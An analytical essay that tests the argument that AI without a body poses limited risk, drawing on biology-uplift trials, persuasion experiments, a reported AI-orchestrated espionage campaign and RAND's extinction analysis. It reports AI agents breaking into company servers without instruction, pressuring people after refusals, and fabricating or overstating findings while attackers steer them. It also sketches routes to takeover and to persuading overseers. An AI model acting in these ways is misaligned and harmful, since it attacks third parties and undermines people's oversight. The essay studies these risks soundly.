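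Some outside defences worked. PyPI removed the malicious package within about an hour, and the maintainer said no. AISI warned that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Monitoring, automatic checks and a suspicious volunteer protected people. The agents' lack of bodies did not protect them, except perhaps when Mythos 5 could not pay for a phone number, which only slowed it down.

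The agents still depended on their developers' computers, so OpenAI and AISI could end every run once they knew what was going on. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself elsewhere. The incidents therefore fell short of a full loss of control and show only that agents can get past people who are not watching.

So far, the companies have decided whether outsiders learn of such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that they could choose whether to tell a victim, and both said they would welcome a legal duty. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government accepted all the recommendations of its review in November. The government plans to require companies to report such incidents and to set up an AI safety regulator, under legislation due in 2027.

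### From software to power, water and hospitals

The sceptic's best point is that the harm stayed in software, since none of the disclosures describes damaged equipment, an injury or an interrupted public service. But software now runs a lot of equipment. In a power grid or a waterworks, small industrial computers read sensors and switch breakers, pumps and valves, and control-room staff direct these computers from ordinary screens. Anyone who can send the same commands can operate the equipment from anywhere.

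People have disrupted physical services through computer systems several times. In 2000 a former contractor in Queensland sent radio commands to a council's sewage pumps and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and waterways. In December 2015 intruders switched off substations at three Ukrainian power companies and left roughly 225,000 customers without electricity for several hours. When the WannaCry worm locked computers across England's health service in 2017, staff cancelled thousands of appointments and some emergency departments turned ambulances away. Nobody had deliberately tampered with a medical device, but the hospitals could not work normally without their records and scheduling systems.

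These examples need different amounts of physical understanding. Locking a hospital's computers takes none, so an AI system's poor grasp of objects is no obstacle. Turning off a substation takes some knowledge of the control software. Wrecking machines, as Stuxnet did, takes detailed knowledge of how a particular plant behaves and what will break its equipment. Operators also often keep control systems separate from office networks, so an intruder who has reached a company's files usually still has to get into the systems that run its pumps. The 2026 agents got into ordinary company networks, which is often the first stage of such an attack, but this doesn't show whether they could carry out the later stages.

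In Ukraine, crews drove to the substations and restored the power by hand, which they could do because the equipment still had manual switches. This supports a modest version of the embodiment argument, since an attacker that exists only in software cannot stop an engineer from closing a breaker. This protection is weaker where operators have removed manual controls, or where the attack damages parts that take months to replace.

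Some agents will be able to reach physical equipment without breaking in. Anthropic has begun to preview a shared specification that lets AI agents operate physical devices, with research laboratories and advanced manufacturers as its first users. The specification is meant to make this safe, and it will probably be safer than having each laboratory improvise its own connection. But an agent with permission to run a machine could cause physical damage if it responded to a refused command as the Medicare agent responded to a refused request.

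## Misuse: a laboratory trial with novices and an espionage campaign

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without being told to, but in misuse a person chooses the goal and can do any physical work it requires. The embodiment objection then narrows to the claim that a model without a body can teach that person little about physical work. Biological weapons are the hardest test of this claim, because making one takes laboratory work and the harm could be enormous.

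### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the narrower claim in a trial with 153 people recruited around Boston. Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

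Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, about four working weeks in total. Staff taught everyone laboratory safety and gave them four hours of practice with language models, but did not teach laboratory techniques. Each task came with a goal and no instructions. The model group had the newest systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. The other group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but the network blocked its access to chatbots.

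The participants had to measure out tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a virus and quantify RNA. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from its genetic code. The virus was low-risk and could not replicate by itself. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

Four people in the model group completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the rates for each task.

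| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Quantifying RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Whole core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Models made no statistically significant difference, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real one. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that at the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

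The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that a novice with language models is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without them (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of any benefit is about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is best read as a rough estimate of the effect's size, though it does make a very large benefit unlikely. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these aren't 21 separate confirmations, because a participant who gets past one step is in a position to pass the next.

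Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. They also associated a fivefold benefit in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

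The figures for single tasks don't show that a small number of people did well at everything. If success at each core task had been independent of the others, only 1% or 2% of either group would have finished the sequence, but the actual figures were several times higher. This is partly due to the design, which required participants to succeed with cells before attempting the virus. Still, one person in fifteen in the internet group finished in eight weeks with no teacher and no AI, and for misuse those few matter more than the average.

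### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Tacit skill explains the result. A model can write out a procedure, but the text does not convey what a healthy dish of cells looks like or how to move without contaminating it. A novice may not notice a mistake, and one who does often cannot describe it well enough for the model to correct it. Dreyfus's account of skill would predict this, since it holds that good rules alone do not make a novice skilled.

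Some of the trial's findings fit the explanation well. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and videos can show what text leaves out. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model users also lost some faith in the models, while the group without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, makes the related point that a textbook alone does not teach someone why a delicate experiment failed or how to fix the next one.

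But the models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on sterile habits and on judging cells by eye, skills that students traditionally learn from a mentor. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group succeeded, against 63% of the others, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The models gave no advantage in assembling DNA, which begins with work that a person can do entirely on a computer. If physical skill had been the only obstacle, the results should have been the other way round.

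*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers an explanation based on the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks from the DNA task, in which people first had to choose the right materials from a supplied set. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them produced the right DNA, so most seemed to have failed at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested a mix of right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones.

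| Model group in the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On this count, 41% of people who started lab work with a workable plan succeeded, about twice the rate the original figures implied. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

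The reanalysis weakens the tacit-skill explanation but doesn't eliminate it, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Those who chose a workable plan may also have been more able, in which case their 41% success rate overstates how well the others would have done with better advice. But some of what looked like a physical barrier in 2025 was the result of poor advice, and advice improves with each new model.

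### Which skills take years

Scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, think people use the term "tacit knowledge" for too many different things. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
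| Carrying out a long procedure without missing a step | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

The manual skills are at the quick end of this list, and the skills at the slow end depend on judgement. That is awkward for the embodiment argument, because a novice might in principle get judgement about unfamiliar failures through a screen. The pattern fits Dreyfus's view better than it first appears, since he thought expert judgement grows out of long bodily practice. But a model that diagnosed the failure correctly would be useful however it had acquired its judgement.

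Jia and colleagues go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. The trial partly supports this, since over half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher. But after eight weeks fewer than one participant in five had produced even an easy virus, so foundational skills do not quickly lead to a finished product. Jia and colleagues also cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 or so students a year who enter a competition in engineering living systems. These figures show how many people already have the skills, but those students mostly have instructors, so the figures are weak evidence about people learning alone.

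### Written tests and the people who do better

On written tests, models passed the experts some time ago. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 hard questions about why experiments go wrong. According to Hindustan Times, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices helped by models scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Here too, the models often did better alone than when novices used them.

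Models gave novices a fourfold gain at the computer and at most a modest one in the laboratory, and bodily skill accounts for only part of the difference. Experts write the test questions in exact technical language and include the relevant observations, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice those observations and decide to mention them. Forty per cent of the trial's model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph would have been an easy way to show what they lacked the vocabulary to describe. But Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use of the models nor more pictures predicted success with the cells, so encouraging people to use the models more may not be enough.

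Luca Righetti, another senior author, argued in a post for METR (2026) that trials like this one may underestimate what models could do in practice, because participants may be slow to learn to use the models and outsiders can take months to build better tools around a new one. Four new models came out while the trial was running. He would like to see such trials about twice a year, and thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people able to run them rather than a lack of money. This one cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year.

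Other features of the trial made it easier than real life. The organisers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to find, and they tested the steps separately. But an attacker could study at home, take longer than eight weeks and ask a friend for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence on novices doing laboratory work is over a year old, which is a long time in this field. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had only ten participants and was equally inconclusive, though its results slightly favoured the models.

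The trial also gives no direct evidence about trained people. The embodiment objection is weakest for them, because they already have the hands-on skills and need only the knowledge. Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that PhD-level biologists wrote better plans with a model than with the internet alone, scoring 0.64 against 0.37 in a test of catastrophic scenarios, though even the best plans were not fully workable. In a similar OpenAI exercise in 2024, experts gained more than students, but the gains were not statistically significant.

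Developers ran these exercises on paper to test their own models. No one seems to have measured how much models help experts in a laboratory. Righetti explains that this is harder to do because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at something new is difficult to define, and the research itself could be dangerous. The lack of such a study is the most important gap in the evidence, since a small trained group could far more plausibly make a biological weapon than a beginner with a chatbot.

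### Laboratories that run themselves

An AI system might also do laboratory work without a novice. OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a target protein by 40%, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. An automated laboratory avoids most of the problems that defeated the robot arms that tried to cap pens and stack bowls, because it handles standard containers in fixed positions and doesn't need to judge an unfamiliar object by touch. The machine also supplies the tacit skill of moving liquid accurately.

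Laboratory work also requires deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them to choose the next step. They marked each answer against 20 to 22 points drawn from the laboratory's own decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the points and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other models scored under 30%. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next experiment. With a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

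There are reasons for caution about the scores: each agent attempted each task once, the laboratory's own decision may not have been the only good one, and the test comes from a company that is looking for partners in this work. But the contrast with GPT-5's protein project makes sense. That project had a single number to improve and thousands of attempts, so trial and error could replace judgement. An agent that must pick one experiment from many possibilities cannot rely on this. Automation therefore removes the need for manual skill sooner than the need for skilled judgement, which it removes only where results are quick and easy to measure.

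For now, people also own the robotic laboratory, stock it, repair it and decide whose experiments it will run, so someone with bad intentions would have to get past them. That is a real protection, but it depends on the owners' willingness to check what they are asked to make. An AI's lack of a body adds no protection when the laboratory can do the physical work.

### The espionage campaign

Breaking into computers requires no laboratory or manual skill. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company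 confirmed that a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

The operators built software that divided an attack into small technical jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. Claude's training makes it reluctant to help with attacks, so the operators also told it that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

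| Stage | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose them and set up the campaign |
| Surveying a target's systems | Nearly everything | Gave the first instructions |
| Breaking in | Found weaknesses and prepared the attack | Reviewed the findings and gave approval |
| Moving further in | Tried out stolen credentials | Authorised access to sensitive systems |
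| Taking data | Sorted it by its likely value | Decided what to take |

None of these stages needed a body, and people kept only the decisions for themselves. In the two examples for which the company gives times, Claude worked for one to six hours while a person spent two to twenty minutes. People did little to run the attack, but they chose its aim.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, a weakness also seen with the vending machines, and this limited the operation. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is smaller here than in the DNA task, because a false password fails as soon as somebody tries it, while a novice with the wrong materials may not find out for days.

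Claude's poor grasp of its situation also made it easier for the attackers to use, since a model that had understood where it was and whom it was working for might have refused. This conflicts with the understanding claim's assumption that ignorance makes an AI system less dangerous.

### What outsiders questioned

Security specialists quickly criticised the report. The Stack relayed one consultant's complaint that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has entered their systems. A columnist in SC Media pointed out within a day that it lacked the usual corroboration from government agencies, victims or independent researchers. Dan Tentler, who co-founded the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage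 campaign*. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports doubts about how autonomous the operation had been.

These complaints are fair. The figure of 80% to 90% rests on the volume and speed of requests (up to several per second) and on how little text the model produced compared with the data it took in. That is good evidence that no person was reading every step, but it doesn't settle how to measure the human share of the work. Measured by time, the people in Anthropic's examples did closer to 5% of the work than 10% or 20%, but a count that included building the attack software would give them much more. The company also benefits from a story in which its model is powerful and closely monitored.

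Later events have made the report's most doubted claim easier to believe. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, agents got into a company's servers without any person directing them, so it is not far-fetched that weaker agents did much of the work for a skilled team ten months earlier. The details of the 2025 campaign still depend on Anthropic's word. The company has since described many more cases. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of research on malicious software, links to a misuse report from September 2026 and lists 37 group labels under it. A label alone doesn't show how much of a group's work the AI did.

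The espionage campaign is weaker evidence about beginners. Anthropic warns that less experienced groups may now be able to mount attacks on this scale, but the group it caught was well resourced and professionally organised. It knew which organisations were worth attacking, could build a system around Claude, and could tell real findings from invented ones. The case does show that a skilled team can hand most of its technical work to software.

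### Where hands-on skill is a barrier

In 2025, lack of hands-on skill was a real barrier for untrained people trying to make a biological agent, though bad advice made it look higher than it was. Trained biologists have mostly overcome that barrier without AI, so for them the question is how much a model adds to what they already know. Computer intrusion has no such barrier. Intruders need judgement and some technical knowledge, and models can supply a growing part of both.

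These cases give the sceptic some support. The attack that needed no physical work was espionage, which harmed its victims but killed no one, while biological weapons, which could kill the most people, still require practised people or expensive machines. This is a better argument about misuse than the general claim that AI has no body. But it applies only to biology, and the need for skill or equipment stops only people who cannot get training, hire someone who has it, or gain access to an automated laboratory.

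## Persuasion: experiments against expert humans

Brooks's third condition for a dangerous AI was a deep understanding of people, because it would have to outwit them. Nobody has a good measure of understanding, but researchers can fairly easily measure whether an AI system changes people's minds and whether skilled humans do it better. In the preprint *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled humans in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford or AISI, recruited 6,923 people to be persuaded and analysed 18,978 conversations.

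### Champions in a chat window

In the first three experiments, participants from the online research site Prolific rated how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly matched each of them with an AI system, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. The conversations were typed and typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person. Participants then rated the position again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings from the control group, after adjusting for initial ratings.

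The AI systems were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue from facts. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to competitive debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the positions they thought they could argue best and competed for a top prize of £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation.

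| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the positions a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
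| AI systems | 6 models | Instructions only | About 13 |

The coaching tool let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but they improved by only about one point, which could be chance. The researchers also estimated a score for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and the highest was four points below the AI average.

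The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6) and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. That figure comes from 13 group averages, which makes a close fit easier to get, but the restricted AI's result is consistent with it.

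So the AI systems seem to have won through the volume of what they said, not by reading their partners better. This doesn't support the idea that the models had the deep understanding Brooks described, but it suggests that they didn't need it to win.

### Money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured how much people donated to charity. Eighteen canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, competed against Claude Opus 4.6. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

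Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, roughly three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence gap between Claude and the canvassers is much more certain (11.3 to 18.1). Claude persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave. Participants also rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

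### What makes a model persuasive, and what it costs

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, explains more about what makes the models persuasive. In it, 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and the researchers varied how the models were built and instructed.

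| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Generating at least 12 replies and sending the one predicted to persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

The last row matters most for Brooks's condition. Telling a model about a person's views, age, politics and reasons barely made it more persuasive. If persuasion depended on understanding the person, this information should have helped a good deal. A defender of Brooks could fairly reply that deep understanding requires much more than a few facts about somebody, and might help much more.

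The second row matters for misuse. Choosing among candidate replies made an open model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive system therefore does not need the largest models or their developers' permission.

Greater persuasiveness usually came with less accuracy. Fact-checking software, which the researchers tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to argue from facts. GPT-4.5 dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment. For a system that combined every persuasive feature, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

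The false claims don't appear to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, and the audience doesn't filter them out. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied.

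### Whether influence needs a body or an understanding

Someone who thinks intelligence depends on having a body can accept all these results and still object that a language model only imitates an understanding of people and so has, in Brooks's terms, performance without competence.

Text chat also removes the cues people normally use to decide whom to trust. On the doorstep, people can see a canvasser's face and manner, and they know the canvasser took the trouble to come. Someone who makes a promise in person can be found later and blamed. The 2026 experiments hid all this, so they did not test the part of canvassing that requires a body. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that rapport, the speaker's standing and "embodied empathy" may count for more in a courtroom or a negotiation. They also note that disabling copy and paste may have slowed the human persuaders.

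Speech might narrow the gap for a simpler reason. At an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, a debater could say nearly 240 words in the time it took to type 54. An AI with a voice could not speak much faster, since people can only listen so quickly. If debaters win by saying more, a spoken debate would be much more even, although this has little to do with bodies.

There is less evidence than one might expect that physical presence itself persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues cite large studies which found that political messages work only slightly better as video than as text, and that adding attentive, non-judgmental listening to a video conversation did not make it more persuasive. AI also doesn't need to be mistaken for a human to persuade people. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments before recent elections in which researchers told participants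 in advance that they would be talking to AI. About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland still changed how they said they would vote, as did about one in 25 in the United States.

Relationships are a more likely source of a human advantage in persuasion than physical presence. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects* estimates that messages people sent their friends through a texting app before the 2018 American midterms raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 15.3. The messages were text, but they drew on trust from friendships, which people mostly form in person. An AI stranger has no such history with the recipient, unless it takes over a friend's account.

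An AI system can influence people even if it only imitates understanding. Save the Children received the money whether or not Claude understood what poverty is like. A lack of understanding reduces the danger only if it makes the system less persuasive, and in these experiments the system was no less persuasive than people who do understand.

But Brooks wrote about outwitting people, which implies an opponent. The participants had no stake in the argument and no reason to suspect their partner. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed in AISI's tests did have reason to be suspicious, and refused. One refusal doesn't settle much, but the maintainer was in a different kind of contest from a paid survey. Brooks's condition looks too strong for changing the mind of a stranger who is willing to listen, but it may still hold for a long struggle with alert opponents, which the experiments don't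 test.

### From a small gift to a harmful act

Most people would be happy to admit to giving part of an unexpected £1 to a well-known charity. Someone asked to do something harmful has more to lose and has reasons to hesitate. No ethical experiment can directly measure whether AI could persuade people to do harm, but one study helps to show how AI gets people to act.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address on an outside website. A conversation with an AI, averaging seven minutes, raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Arguing from facts was among the best ways to change opinions but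 the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

The gains in signing were concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI was mostly prompting sympathisers to act, not converting opponents. This is partly reassuring for harmful acts, because few people already want to help with one. But it also suggests that an AI system, or a person misusing one, would do better to search for those few than to argue with everybody else, and holding thousands of conversations at once is a good way to find them.

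The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the later experiments rated their positions again. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

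The fading of persuasive effects matters a great deal for an election months away and for any attempt to build a loyal following. It doesn't protect a target who only has to approve a payment or open a file during the conversation. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

### Texting voters in 2026

Political campaigns have now tried persuasive AI on people who did not sign up for it. Before the American midterms in November, several used AI agents to text voters and answer their replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives figures from the campaigns and their suppliers, and two other outlets covered a spring election for the Wisconsin Supreme Court.

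| Campaign or supplier | People or texts | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace Parsi, candidate for Congress in West Virginia | 23,000 texts | About 400 | 1.7% |
| Vector Political, a Democratic firm | Over 3 million texts | Over 35,000 | About 1.2% |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court race | Over 1 million voters | Over 10,000 | About 1% |

The Wisconsin figures come from KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the assistant there targeted voters the campaign had identified as undecided. The campaign's candidate won by a large margin, but without a comparison group, we can't tell from the result what the texts contributed. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* gives a higher response rate of 5% to 10%, though a reply may not lead to a conversation.

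There seems to be no published randomised trial of AI persuasion in a real 2026 campaign. The available evidence fits Simon's view, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), that the hard part is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving is useful but would not transform an election. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues also expect lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult to achieve at scale.

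In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that laboratory persuasion does not carry over to the real world at all. He points out that Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because campaigns do better or worse than their polls for many reasons, and an advertisement is a one-way message, which the 2025 study found much less persuasive than a conversation. The text messages are stronger evidence, because almost everyone ignored them.

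Vector says that 10% to 20% of the people who reply to its agents stay for at least an hour. It describes one woman who told an agent about coming to terms with her parents' racism and wrote that she had never told anyone before. The agent had identified itself as a digital assistant. Vector is describing its own product, but its account is a reason to doubt that people confide only in someone with a body.

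It is much harder for an AI to get attention from strangers than from people who already work with it, since a person who approves an agent's purchases or reviews its code has to read what it writes. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a system with unintended goals could persuade the people whose job is to check it. Their participants did not have that job, so the experiments don't show whether a trained reviewer would be harder to persuade.

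## Does AI's dependence on human labour limit the risk?

AI systems depend on people to operate power stations, replace broken hardware and make chips. This dependence is the best argument for the action claim. A sceptic can accept everything that agents have done through websites, payments and hired helpers, and still argue that AI could not survive without people. An AI capable of killing everyone would presumably know that it would soon lose its electricity if it did so.

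### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 the research organisation RAND released *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who led the work, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Working with an engineer and a mathematician, he started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. The team then tried to find such a scenario. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

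| Threat | What the team concluded | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible route to extinction | Even all 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors |
| Engineered disease | Possible, but they could not say how likely | A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000, some of them in isolation |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | A true extinction threat in principle | Industry can make gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, but would have to do so in secret and on a vast scale |

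According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND team called the climate scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they could not tell what AI would contribute to it.

Vermeer and his colleagues also worked out what an AI would need in order to finish the job:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
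3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep going without human maintainers.

Vermeer says an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He advises against halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is so uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, watch for pandemics and pay for safety research.

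The fourth requirement is the sceptic's argument about maintenance. In the disease scenario, the people who maintain the machines die along with everyone else, yet the AI still has to reach the communities that have cut themselves off. The team wrote that by then the infrastructure that AI "currently depends on" would almost certainly have shut down. The reasoning is sound. It also means, though Vermeer does not stress this, that if the machines stop, the survivors face hunger and disorder but no longer an opponent, which improves their chances of rebuilding.

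### Finishing the job and starting it

RAND's fourth requirement applies only to an AI that wants to drive humans extinct and keep running afterwards. An agent that would achieve its goal within a week has no reason to care whether the power is still on in a month. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ended their own runs to help the rest. A person who uses AI to spread a disease may not care whether the data centres keep running either.

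In an October 2026 paper, Sienicki and Sienicki observe that AI need not stay active throughout a disaster, because one action in a vulnerable system can set off failures that spread by themselves.

In a section headed "AI Has No Body", Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a body is only one channel of influence. That section concerns what an AI could do while people are still around, whereas Vermeer's team asked whether it could manage without them. The two papers are compatible, because a system can have great influence while people keep it running. Sienicki and Sienicki's evidence is modest. They cite ReAct, an experiment in which a language model alternated written reasoning with actions, and Toolformer, in which a model learned to call other programs, but they say neither shows that a model could reliably run critical infrastructure.

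The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns the public about existential risks, criticised RAND's focus on extinction on different grounds. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered after Germany bombed Rotterdam in May 1940, killing about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in this way could then take its time deciding what to do with everyone else.

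The comparison leaves out the German army, which was already in the country and has no equivalent in a system made of software. The occupation that followed is more instructive, because Dutch officials and railway workers kept the country running for more than four years, though few of them had wanted the Germans there. When the railway workers went on strike in September 1944, the Germans ran military trains with their own staff and blocked food shipments to the west of the country, which contributed to a famine that winter. So a ruler can depend on people's labour for years without answering to them, provided it can make refusing worse for them than obeying. An AI without soldiers of its own probably could not threaten people so effectively.

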